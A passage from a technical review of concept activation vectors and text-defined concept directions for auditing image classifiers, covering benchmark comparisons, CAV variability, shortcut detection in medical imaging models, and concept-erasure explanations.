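They used the same two measures as in their test of layers. Concept accuracy is the percentage of test images that a CAV classifies correctly, and the concept-to-class score is the average cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between a CAV and the gradient of a related class. In the ResNet-50 results below, OA-TCAV is an example-based method that adds adversarial training, and Text-to-Concept is the method of Moayeri and colleagues as Huang's group implemented it.

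| Method | Concept accuracy (%) | Concept-to-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based CAV | 71.34 | 7.20 |
| Text-to-Concept | 72.40 | 8.73 |
| OA-TCAV | 73.24 | 10.90 |
| LG-CAV, score matching only | 67.52 | 5.99 |
| LG-CAV with Gaussian alignment | 74.19 | 16.92 |
| LG-CAV with alignment and prompt ensembling | 75.63 | 20.51 |
| Full LG-CAV | 76.48 | 26.05 |

The full method was 5.1 points more accurate than the example-based CAV on this network. Across the ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs, its lead ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 points. Chance variation between runs can't explain gaps this large. On the ResNet-18, for example, where the lead was 8.5 points, the standard deviation over four runs was below 0.4 points for both methods.

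But full LG-CAV also learned from the 20 labelled images, so the comparison shows that adding a description to a few labelled images improves the CAV, not that a description can replace the images.

The Text-to-Concept result is more relevant to someone who has only a description, because the method needs no labelled images of the concept. It consistently beat the example-based CAV, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, on the same ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs. So text alone did about as well as ten positive and ten negative images. This roughly agrees with Radford and colleagues, who found that classifiers CLIP made from text matched ones fitted to four labelled images per class.

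Text-to-Concept might have done even better with a map from the target model's features to CLIP's. Huang and colleagues describe its map as going the other way, which gives a pattern, and filters are better at detection. Concept accuracy also depends on the threshold the analyst sets for deciding whether an image has the concept. AUROC would have compared the directions without requiring a threshold.

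### A weak baseline

Twenty images are very few for fitting a vector with 2,048 entries. Infinitely many directions separate 20 points perfectly in a space that large, and most of them will do worse on new images. Huang and colleagues chose 20 to imitate a shortage of images, and they found that example-based CAVs improve with more training images. The published lead over the baseline is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare for a user who has 50 or 100 images per concept.

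The training schedule may have further weakened the baseline. Every method trained for ten passes over its data at the same learning rate. For the baseline, ten passes over 20 images give at most 200 updates, whereas LG-CAV also trained on 1,000 probe images. A difference of means needs no training schedule and would have been a useful additional baseline.

The choice of joint model also affected the results. For a ResNet-18, LG-CAV's accuracy was 76.12% with a CLIP model built on a ResNet, 77.45% with the CLIP ViT-L/14 used in the main experiments, and 79.90% with EVA-CLIP, an improved variant. All three beat the baseline of 68.92%, so the advantage did not depend on one particular joint model. Using another joint model would probably change the size of the lead by a few points.

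### Related concepts and classes

The gap in the concept-to-class results, 26.05 against 7.20, looks much larger than the gap in accuracy, but it is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues matched concepts to classes by comparing the names of the two with all-mpnet-base-v2, a language model that embeds text, and keeping the pairs with a similarity above 0.6. This selects pairs whose names have similar meanings, which is no evidence that the classifier uses the concept to recognise the class.

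The score also counts a larger cosine as better, although nobody knows the correct value for any pair. A CAV that copied the class's weight vector would get the maximum of 100, but it would be useless for testing whether the class depends on the concept because it would always indicate a strong dependence. Unrelated pairs would help detect this problem, but the average includes only related ones.

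LG-CAV's probe images may push its directions towards the classes. They include the highest-scoring images from ImageNet, which was used to train the target models and has about 1,280 training images per class. When a concept is close in meaning to a class, most of the 500 highest-scoring probe images could come from that class. Fitting a direction to them would then be much like fitting one to the class itself, so the direction would have a high cosine similarity with the class's gradient.

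Huang and colleagues also report that, on the ResNet-50, the derivative was positive for 83.85% of the same pairs with example-based CAVs and 98.24% with LG-CAVs. The two kinds of CAV must therefore have given different signs for at least 14% of the pairs. If the pairs are right, the LG-CAVs usually gave the correct sign in those cases, but either way the choice of method would have changed the conclusion of a sensitivity test for them.

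### How closely LG-CAV follows the joint model

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tested LG-CAVs made without labelled images. They took descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes from Wikipedia, such as "a dog animal with hard, wiry, and straight coat". For each description, CLIP picked the 50 test images that fitted it best, and the researchers measured what share of those 50 were among the 100 images with the highest LG-CAV scores. The average share was 76.88% for the ResNet-50 and ranged from 73% to 86% across nine networks, compared with about 5% for random vectors.

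These LG-CAVs reproduced most of CLIP's choices, as they were trained to do. The test uses CLIP's choices as the ground truth, so a CAV that copied CLIP's mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them. It measures how much of CLIP's ranking is preserved in the target model's space.

### Finding words for a CAV

Researchers can also test the match in reverse, by starting from a CAV and looking for words that describe it. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, did this for CAVs whose meaning they already knew. They took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and obtained one CAV per class at the last convolutional layer. For each CAV, they collected the 100 ImageNet images, or parts of images, that matched it best. They then used CLIP to compare these with 20,000 common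 English words, ranked the words by how specifically they described the images, and combined the top five into one description.

The method gave suitable descriptions for nine of the ten CAVs. For example, it described the CAV for "airplane" as "aircraft", the one for "automobile" as "vehicle" and the one for "ship" as "sailing". The exception was the CAV for "frog", which it described as "mating", with "frog" in fifth place. Picking nine suitable words out of 20,000 by chance is practically impossible, so this is good evidence that the words fit the best-matching images.

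On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method found suitable words for every digit except "one". Its top three words for "one" were, in order, "makefile" (a type of programming file), "hostname" and "indices". Schmalwasser and colleagues had chosen both datasets because CLIP classifies them well, with accuracies of 96.2% and 87.2%. High overall accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee suitable words for every concept.

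Class names are also an easy case, since the classifier is trained to separate them. In a harder test, Schmalwasser and colleagues used an automatic method to discover CAVs in the first block of a ResNet-50 trained on 50 kinds of animal. The descriptions for one CAV, which seemed to respond to white, included "inbox" and "incorporate". The researchers attribute such errors to limitations of CLIP. Since captions seldom mention plain colours and simple shapes, text may be a poor match for CAVs in early layers even when the CAVs are clear.

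Moayeri and colleagues turned vectors into words without using a set of top images. They took the weight vector for each ImageNet class from a classifier's final layer, mapped it into CLIP's space and had a text generator turn the result into one word. Human annotators saw the word beside pictures of the class and judged whether it was relevant. They accepted 95.14% of the words for a ResNet-50 and more than 92% for each of two transformers. Relevance is a lenient standard, because "dog" is relevant to every breed of dog. The result is still somewhat surprising, since the map was fitted to image activations, not weight vectors.

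All these tests check only which images or words match a vector. A CAV could pass them and still give wrong derivatives, as (1, 0) would in the example at the start of this section.

### Text and image vectors inside one model

Two studies from 2026 compute directions for the same concept from text and from images. They measure the angle between the two directions and also test steering with them. Both studies use multimodal models, in which text and images pass through the same layers, so vectors computed from the model's activations on either one can be compared in the same space.

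Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, studied six emotions in three models that take images and text as input. They made a text vector for each emotion by averaging a model's activations over stories about it, and made image vectors the same way from photographs of faces and from synthetic pictures. They then subtracted the average over all six emotions from each vector and removed directions in which neutral material varied most. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31.

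They then added the vectors to each model's activations while it processed pictures of faces. In Qwen3-VL, an image vector raised the log-probability of the emotion it represented by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random vectors of the same length had almost none. A text vector could therefore have nearly the same effect as an image vector more than 70 degrees away from it.

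This is possible if much of each vector has no effect on the output. Suppose two vectors of length one each have a component of 0.5 along a shared direction, and their remaining parts are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the later layers respond only to the shared direction, both vectors will have the same effect.

A similar thing can happen in an ordinary classifier. The final layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, so the activations can move in at least 1,048 dimensions without changing any logit. Two CAVs that differ only in those dimensions give identical derivatives for every class.

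Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, computed text and image vectors for eight concepts in models that generate both text and images. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of pictures, and the two items in each pair differed only in the concept. In UniAR, the text and image vectors for happy versus sad had a cosine similarity of 0.47 in the middle layers. In Emu3.5, the similarity was close to zero for every concept except colour.

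Their measure of steering was recovery, which divides the success of a vector from the other medium by the success of a vector from the same medium. A language model judged success by choosing which of two outputs, one steered and one not, showed more of the concept. At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text. The averages over all three models varied a lot between concepts:

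| Concept | Text vectors steering images | Image vectors steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Cosine similarity predicted recovery only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.38. In Emu3.5, text vectors steered images slightly better on average than image vectors did, even though the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. Zeng and colleagues think this is mainly because the image vectors in that model were weak. Recovery compares each vector over its own usable range of strengths, and vectors from the other medium needed stronger settings. A recovery near 1 therefore doesn't mean that steps of equal length had equal effects.

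These studies are good evidence that a low cosine doesn't rule out a functional match, but they don't establish whether a text-defined direction works in a separately trained image classifier. In that setting, the joint model and the probe images can introduce errors into the CAV, whereas the multimodal models needed neither. The multimodal models had also learned to connect words with pictures during training, which an ImageNet classifier had not, so their layers are more likely to represent "sad" in a story and sadness in a face similarly.

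Xing and colleagues came closer by mapping image vectors for emotions from one model, Ministral-3, to another, Qwen3-VL, with a transformation fitted to both models' activations on the same probe images. Without this transformation, matching vectors from the two models had a cosine near zero. The average rose to 0.47 with ImageNet pictures as probe images and to 0.70 with neutral faces. The mapped vectors could also steer Qwen3-VL. So a direction can be mapped between separately trained models using probe images, and images from the concept's own domain seem to work better than general ones. But the vectors came from images, and both models had been trained with text, so this doesn't test text-defined directions in an ordinary classifier.

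### The reference varies too

A low cosine between a text-defined direction and an example-based CAV may be due to the CAV, which changes when it is refitted with different images. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the variance of a CAV, summed over its entries, falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random negative images. This pattern held in experiments with 10 to 300 negatives on several image classifiers and on models for text and tabular data.

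The analysis keeps the positive images fixed, however, and positives are usually the scarcer kind. For a difference of means, the variance from both sources is easy to work out. If single images vary by an amount $V$ in each set, and the analyst has $n$ positives and $N$ negatives,

$$\text{variance of the CAV} = \frac{V}{n} + \frac{V}{N} .$$

With ten of each, this is 0.2 $V$. Raising the number of random negatives to 300 lowers it only to about 0.103 $V$, because the ten positives still contribute 0.1 $V$ however many negatives are used.

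*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that the variance of TCAV scores, unlike that of the CAVs themselves, often stops falling as *N* grows. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, and when an image's derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV is enough to flip its sign. The paper recommends averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of negatives. For a stable CAV, it recommends using a difference of means with as many negatives as possible.

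This variability limits how well any text-defined direction can agree with an example-based CAV. Let $m$ be the direction that repeated fits have in common, and write two independent refits, both of length one, as

$$r_1 = c\,m + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; e_1, \qquad r_2 = c\,m + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; e_2 ,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are random errors at right angles to $m$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two errors are also nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine similarity between the refits is about $c^2$. If it is 0.5, then $c$ is about 0.71. A perfect text-defined direction, equal to $m$ itself, could expect a cosine of only 0.71 with either refit.

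By the same reasoning, dividing the observed cosine by $c$ corrects it to estimate the cosine with $m$. An observed value of 0.35 would become 0.35 / 0.71 = 0.49. This requires refits with entirely separate images. If the refits share positive images, they will agree too well and the correction will be too small.

The direction $m$ is also not necessarily correct. Every refit with pictures of CEOs will probably include suits, and averaging a thousand refits won't remove the effect of the suits. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* cites earlier work in which CAVs for one concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections. A text-defined direction that disagrees with the CAV from one collection might agree better with the CAV from another.

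The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 is then nine standard deviations above zero, although projecting one vector onto the other keeps only 4% of its squared length. A statistically significant cosine therefore doesn't show that a text-defined direction closely matches an example-based one.

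Real activations are also far from random. In UniAR's middle layers, two arbitrary activation vectors from the same medium had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before Zeng and colleagues subtracted the mean. CAVs for unrelated concepts can share components too, so a more realistic baseline is the cosine similarity between the example-based CAV and text-defined directions for other concepts.

### Checking a direction with a few labelled images

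Suppose an analyst has a text-defined direction for "striped" and 20 images with stripes and 20 without, none of which played any part in making it. The images without stripes should otherwise resemble those with them. That is enough for a rough check at the penultimate layer:

1. **Find out how reliable the images are.** Split them at random into two halves, each with ten positives and ten negatives. Compute a difference of means in each half and take the cosine similarity between the two, $\rho$. Repeat this for several splits and average the results. If $\rho$ is no higher than the cosine between unrelated concepts, there are too few images to judge the angle.

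2. **Compare the angles.** Compute the difference of means from all 40 images and its cosine with the text-defined direction. Since a difference of means is a pattern direction, the text-defined direction should be a pattern too. In the worked example of the previous section, the filter and the pattern for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.71, although neither contained any error. The highest value to expect is $\sqrt{2\rho/(1+\rho)}$, which is 0.82 when $\rho$ is 0.5. Do the same with text-defined directions for about 50 other concepts. The one for "striped" should come out at or near the top.

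3. **Compare the rankings.** Score the 40 images along the text-defined filter and compute the AUROC. For comparison, fit an example-based filter to one half of the images, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. With 20 images of each kind, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a difference of a few hundredths means nothing.

4. **Compare the class sensitivities.** Multiply the final layer's weight matrix by each pattern to get the derivatives for all classes, and correlate the two lists. The correlation between the lists from the two halves shows how much agreement to expect. Check the signs separately for the classes that matter, because a high correlation over a thousand classes can hide a wrong sign for one of them.

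5. **Compare the effects of a realistic step.** Move the activations of some unstriped images by the distance between the two class means, once along each pattern, and see whether the same predictions change. In an earlier layer this step is more informative, because there the derivatives don't determine the effect of a large movement.

A text-defined direction may rank images well even though its derivatives disagree with those from both halves, while the halves agree with each other. Such a direction is suitable for finding images but unsafe for testing sensitivity. To find the cause of a disagreement, the analyst can look at the images whose ranks differ most between the text-defined direction and the example-based CAV. If the CAV ranks suits near the top and the text-defined direction ranks zebras there, the labelled images are the more likely source of the problem.

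## Using text-defined directions to test and debug a classifier

A classifier's activations can encode a concept that doesn't affect its predictions. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that rises in indoor scenes and one that rises with stripes, and the logit for "zebra" is twice the stripe activation. The direction (1, 0) detects indoor scenes perfectly, but moving the activations along it doesn't change the zebra logit. Debugging requires knowing which concepts the classifier uses, and detecting a concept, even perfectly, doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

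### Explaining errors on new data

Moayeri and colleagues used text to compare ImageNet with ObjectNet, a test set that classifiers trained on ImageNet find difficult. They measured how similar each set's mapped image features were to text concepts. The similarities for "indoors" differed greatly between the two sets because ObjectNet's photographs come from people's homes. An analyst who didn't know where the photographs came from could have learned this from the similarities.

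The comparison shows that the features contain the concept, but it doesn't show that indoor scenes cause the errors. ObjectNet also has photos of objects from unusual angles, which may contribute more to the errors.

At the penultimate layer, the analyst can combine the shift in the data with the classifier's sensitivity. Let $w$ be the weights of a class, and let $\bar{a}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ be the average activations on the two image sets. The class's average logit changes by exactly $w \cdot (\bar{a}_{\text{new}} - \bar{a}_{\text{old}})$. If the average concept score rises by $\Delta s$, and the pattern direction $p$ gives the change in activations per unit of score, then

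$$\text{change in logit associated with the concept} \approx \Delta s \, (w \cdot p) .$$

Suppose the average logit for "chair" falls by 1.2 on chair pictures, the "indoors" score rises by 0.1, and the derivative $w \cdot p$ is −3. The shift towards indoor scenes accounts for a fall of 0.3, a quarter of the total. If the derivative were close to zero, "indoors" would describe the new pictures correctly but explain almost none of the fall. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the pattern, which may also include things that accompany indoor scenes, such as dim light.

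### From a ranking to a confirmed fault

When there is no second dataset to compare, the analyst can start from the classifier. The procedure that Nicolson and colleagues propose begins with a ranking, and later work adds checks to it:

1. Compute the directional derivative of one class's logit for a long list of concepts, and sort the list. At the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, 5,000 concepts need only one multiplication of a 5,000 by 2,048 matrix with the class's weights.
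2. Set aside the concepts that ought to matter for the class and look at what remains near the top. Nicolson and colleagues would ideally give this task to an expert in the field, who can also type in new phrases as suspicions arise.
3. Look at the images that score highest along each suspicious direction, since they may show something other than what the phrase describes.
4. Add the suspected feature to some images, or remove it, and see whether the predictions change. Where editing is impractical, collect images in which the feature and the class occur independently.

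The first step is evidence of use, but only along that particular direction. The fourth step tests the feature itself.

For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the top-ranked concepts are usually unsurprising. Those for "cellphone" included "mp3 player", "walkman" and "memory card", and those for "albatross" were mostly other seabirds. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are reliable. But an analyst would set these concepts aside in the second step, so they don't show whether the method can find a fault.

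### The chest X-ray experiment

To test that, Nicolson and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 368,945 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The classifier had one output for "no finding" and four for disorders: atelectasis (a collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid inside the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

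They then trained a second classifier after removing patients who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis also had a device. Devices are easier to detect on an X-ray than atelectasis. A separate model trained to find devices had an AUROC of 0.92, while the standard classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 for atelectasis. The second classifier could therefore learn to detect devices as a shortcut.

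For each class, the researchers ranked 5,000 report sentences by directional derivative and marked which of the top 50 related to the class. A sentence counted if it named or implied the condition. For example, they accepted "bilateral parenchymal opacities" (cloudy areas in both lungs) for edema. The table gives the share of relevant sentences beside each classifier's AUROC. The biased test set omits the same patients as the biased training set.

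| Class | AUROC, standard classifier | AUROC, biased classifier | AUROC, biased classifier on biased test set | Relevant share, standard | Relevant share, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edema | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
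| Mean | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

For atelectasis, the relevant share of the top 50 sentences fell from 0.56 to 0.04, or from 28 sentences to 2, while the number about support devices rose from 13 to 44. The top five were all about devices, beginning with "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which refers to tubes in the windpipe and the stomach. The average relevant share across the other four classes hardly changed, falling from 0.895 to 0.865. Because the change was mostly confined to the class whose training data the researchers had altered, a general decline in the quality of the explanations is an unlikely cause.

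On the ordinary test set, the biased classifier had an AUROC of 0.68 for atelectasis, below the standard classifier's 0.73. On the biased test set, its AUROC was 0.81. A hospital whose own test images had the same bias would see only the 0.81 and might conclude that the classifier was working well. The sentence ranking would be useful in such a case because it revealed the problem without any test images.

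The rise from 0.68 to 0.81 is also some independent evidence that the classifier used the devices, but it isn't conclusive. Nicolson and colleagues don't give the standard classifier's AUROC on the biased test set, so some of the rise may have come from the remaining cases being easier. The biased classifier also had fewer examples of atelectasis to learn from, which may explain part of its lower score on the ordinary test set. Digitally removing the tubes from some X-rays and rerunning the classifier would have been a more direct test.

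### How well the X-ray result generalises

The implanted bias was as strong as possible, since it affected every case of atelectasis. A naturally occurring shortcut would usually be weaker and harder to recognise in the ranking. For example, 13 of the standard classifier's top 50 sentences for atelectasis were about devices, and one of the top five described a nasogastric tube. This could reflect a real, milder shortcut, because many patients with a collapsed lung are seriously ill and have tubes, but it could also be chance. If about a quarter of the 5,000 sentences mentioned devices, a random 50 would contain about 13, and the published results don't include how many of the 5,000 did.

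Nicolson and colleagues also knew the answer in advance, so they knew to count sentences about devices. An analyst without that knowledge would have seen sentences about tubes near the top for both classifiers and might have suspected both. Comparison with a clean classifier made the difference obvious, but in practice a clean version is seldom available. The researchers also judged for themselves how relevant the sentences were.

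The count of 44 sentences overstates the evidence because many report sentences are near-paraphrases, with similar embeddings and therefore similar derivatives. If the direction for one sentence about tubes has a high derivative, the directions for dozens of others will too. The comparison also used only one classifier of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the rankings would vary between training runs.

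Nicolson and colleagues did not compare their method with example-based CAVs. This would have been fairly easy, because they already had the device labels used to create the bias. They could have fitted a CAV to labelled images with and without devices, then checked whether the text-defined direction revealed the bias at least as clearly.

They also did not separate the three possible causes of the irrelevant sentences in their lists: gradient noise, errors in the map, and unexpected features in the classifier. Gradient noise seems the least likely at the penultimate layer, where every image has the same gradient, though the weights may still be partly arbitrary in directions where the activations hardly vary. Training the same classifier several times would help, because sentences that rank high in only one run are probably noise. Fitting the map several times to one classifier would give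 a similar check on the map.

### The trojan competition

A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a network so that a particular trigger in the image produces an output of their choosing. In a competition at the Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning Conference, entrants had to discover for themselves the trojans in vision models trained on ImageNet. Nicolson and colleagues report that they came third with TextCAVs and also used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans.

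The entrants had not made the faults they were testing for, which removes one weakness of the X-ray experiment. Their task was still easier than an ordinary audit, because they knew that each model contained a trojan and could keep trying phrases until one fitted, whereas an auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Nicolson and colleagues don't report how many wrong guesses they made. The result therefore shows that text-defined directions can help a person search for a fault, but not how often using them would produce false alarms about a sound classifier.

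### Testing the ranking against known effects

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* provides stronger evidence that a model uses a concept, because the researchers compared derivatives with the measured effects of changing the images. They tested OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes images and text and answers in text. In their method, Visual Concept Ranking, a joint model scores unlabelled images for each concept, and ridge regression fits a filter direction to the scores. The method then takes the derivative of the answer's log-probability along that direction and averages it over the images.

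A very long concept list adds little running time. With 328 images, a run took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and increasing the list from 500 words to 20,000 added about 8 seconds.

The researchers first built a benchmark from simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red and green objects or squares and circles. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo to label the drawings "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly each feature correlated with the label. They measured a feature's true effect as the average probability of "positive" on drawings with the feature minus the average on drawings without it. The test drawings contained all combinations of the two features equally often, so the features were uncorrelated.

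The correlation between the derivatives and the true effects was 0.53 across 800 combinations of feature, training set and repeat run, so the derivatives accounted for about 28% of the variation in the effects. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed on the two pairs that concerned position, left against right and top against bottom. Joint models may represent position poorly. An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on something in the corner of the image should use another method.

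Two of the six successes depended on a change of wording. The names the researchers had planned to use for empty and filled shapes, and for striped and solid ones, gave no significant result. So they looked at the top-ranked words and used "loops" and "spots" for the first pair and "bars" and "cube" for the second. These words suit the drawings, but choosing them after seeing the results makes the method look more accurate than it would be with words fixed in advance.

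Another experiment distinguished a model's use of a concept from mere correlation. For the pair of red and green objects, red appeared in every positive training drawing and no negative one, while green appeared in 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. The model could therefore learn to treat green as a sign of "negative". In the audit drawings, however, green appeared in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives.

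An audit that only compares the model's outputs with the joint model's scores will make green appear to raise the output, because green and "positive" occur together. In 60 runs over six feature pairs, this audit gave the misleading feature the expected negative sign 18% of the time, compared with 92% for Visual Concept Ranking. The simpler audit had done slightly better when the training and audit drawings had similar correlations. The activations and gradients are therefore most useful when the audit images differ from the training images, which an auditor often can't rule out.

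The 92% slightly overstates accuracy. The researchers counted a negative sign as correct because of how they had built the training set, but red alone separated the training labels perfectly, so a model could have ignored green. Filter directions can give a derivative the wrong sign when the activations are correlated, so it is still reassuring that they usually didn't in these simple drawings.

### Shortcuts in skin diagnosis

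The same researchers then looked for shortcuts they had not created. They asked a 3-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo whether skin lesions were malignant, sometimes with example cases in the prompt. The examples made the model more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for those with lighter skin. The researchers ranked about 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatological terms for each group, with and without examples.

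In three of the four settings, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin), or both were among the concepts that most increased the probability of "malignant". In the fourth, lighter skin with examples in the prompt, neither concept was significant. The images that scored highest for these concepts showed blue and purple ink rather than tattoos or bleeding. Dermatologists often use this ink to mark a lesion for biopsy. The ink is a shortcut because doctors mark the lesions they already suspect.

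This led to the prediction that adding ink marks should raise the probability of "malignant" in three settings but not in the fourth. The researchers drew four purple dots on artificial pictures of bare skin, and the results matched the prediction in all four settings. This is good evidence that the model uses the marks. It also shows that a shortcut can depend on the prompt, so the results of an audit with one prompt may not hold for another.

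They found two more effects in a 4-billion-parameter version. The words "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the probability of "malignant", and the corresponding images showed faces and necks. "Hair" lowered it too, and its top images showed scalps. When the researchers placed skin patches on pictures of faces and scalps, the model gave both a significantly lower probability of "malignant" than it gave plain skin. If the same holds for real patients, the model may miss cancers on the face and scalp. However, the artificial skin contained no lesions, so the tests don't show how often a face, a scalp or an ink mark would change the diagnosis of a real lesion. They also don't show which features of a face matter, because adding a face adds many features at once.

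For chest X-rays from another collection, CheXpert, one of the top concepts for "abnormal" was "wiring". The images that scored highest for it showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. This resembles the shortcut that Nicolson and colleagues implanted, although here nobody had altered the training data to create it. The researchers call it an obvious shortcut, but they did not test this by adding or removing wires, so it remains unconfirmed. The derivative does make "wiring" a good candidate for such a test.

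Long lists also bring in words that make little sense. When a 9-billion-parameter version classified images of fish and golf balls, the leading concepts for golf balls included "dotted" and "putting" but also "pantera" and "acura". Those for fish included "carp" and "freshwater" but also "syndicate". In the skin experiments, the words alone would have misled an analyst into testing tattoos instead of ink. The researchers therefore describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must interpret and validate.

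### Erasing concepts from the activations

Editing images is slow when there are hundreds of suspected concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* describes a method that edits the activations instead. It maps an image's activations into CLIP's space, removes chosen concepts, maps the result back and runs the classifier's last layer on it. If the prediction changes, the method counts the removed concepts as necessary for the original prediction.

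One way to remove a concept is to make the mapped vector $u$ perpendicular to the concept's text vector while leaving the scores of all the other concepts unchanged. Let the columns of $C$ be the concept vectors, and let $\tau$ list the desired scores, with 0 for each erased concept and the original score for each of the others. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$u' = u - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}(C^\top u - \tau) ,$$

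where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. For a single concept vector $c$ of length one, the formula reduces to $u' = u - (c \cdot u)\,c$.

When two concepts overlap, erasing one while keeping the score for the other can also add some of the other's vector to the image's representation. Suppose "boat" and "sea" have vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an image scores 0.5 for "boat". Erasing "boat" while keeping the score for "sea" subtracts 0.78 times the boat vector and adds 0.47 times the sea vector. The prediction may then change because of the added sea vector rather than the removal of "boat".

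Erasing concepts can reveal combinations that a directional derivative can't. Suppose the logit for "ship" is 2 points ahead of the next class, and erasing either "boat" or "sea" reduces the lead by 1.5. Erasing only one leaves "ship" half a point ahead, but erasing both changes the prediction. A contrastive explanation is the smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, which here is "boat" and "sea" together. An abductive explanation is the smallest set that preserves the prediction when every other concept on the list is erased. Here, "boat" alone is one, and so is "sea" alone.

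The researchers tested a zero-shot CLIP classifier, a ResNet-18 and a VGG19 on RIVAL10 and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using lists of 150 to 300 concepts. "Harbour" alone was enough to preserve some correct predictions of "ship", and "forest" alone preserved some of "deer". If these explanations are right, the classifier can sometimes predict the correct class from the background alone. Other explanations were strange, such as one that combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", which was among the five most widely applicable to CLIP's correct predictions of "ship".

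An image usually has many such explanations. For correctly classified cars, the search found about 42 abductive explanations per image for the ResNet-18, and about 548 after the researchers also tried those found for other images. But in all four cases the researchers examined most closely, at least one way of erasing concepts gave five or fewer explanations that together covered every image.

An abductive explanation is often, but not always, enough to keep the prediction the same when erased concepts are restored. To avoid testing every combination of concepts, the search assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction if the explanation is correct. When the researchers checked this by restoring random concepts, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the images. The contrastive explanations don't rely on this assumption.

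### Was the concept really erased?

All of this depends on the maps into CLIP's space and back. To check them, the researchers used example-based CAVs to measure a concept's strength in the original activations and again after the round trip. In one test on images with wheels, erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space lowered the concept's strength only from 0.92 to 0.79, so by this measure most of it remained. Erasing the unrelated concept "ears" also lowered the strength of "wheels", to 0.84, a drop more than half as large.

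The check was lenient. Erasure had to lower a concept's strength, but not to near zero, and for the ResNet-18 the round trip alone could change a strength by as much as 65%. The VGG19 did worse. Its strength for "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 when nothing had been erased, probably because the map has to recover 4,096 activations from CLIP's 512 dimensions.

An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use a concept, because the edit may not have fully erased it. A changed prediction is more informative, but the edit may have damaged something else. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out images whose predictions changed even when nothing was erased. It would also help to erase unrelated concepts with an edit of the same size and count how often the prediction changes.

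The maps also complicate the search for shortcuts. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to judge which concepts were relevant to each class, and the VGG19 had the largest share of irrelevant ones. They suspect that its poor maps caused this, rather than its reasoning. A strange concept in an explanation may come from a faulty map, so an analyst should rule that out before blaming the classifier.

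### Describing the features behind one prediction

TEXTER, the method of Yamauchi and colleagues that returned "whisker spots" for a picture of a cat, explains a single prediction in words. It starts by scoring how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class. With $z$ as the activations for the image and $y_c$ as the logit for class $c$, the contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_j}\!\left(\tfrac{m}{M}\, z\right) ,$$

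which averages the gradient over $M$ = 100 steps from zero up to the actual activations. If the logit is linear in the activations, the contribution is simply the activation times its weight. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. A neuron with a much larger weight contributes nothing if it is inactive in this image, whereas a derivative for the whole class would still count it.

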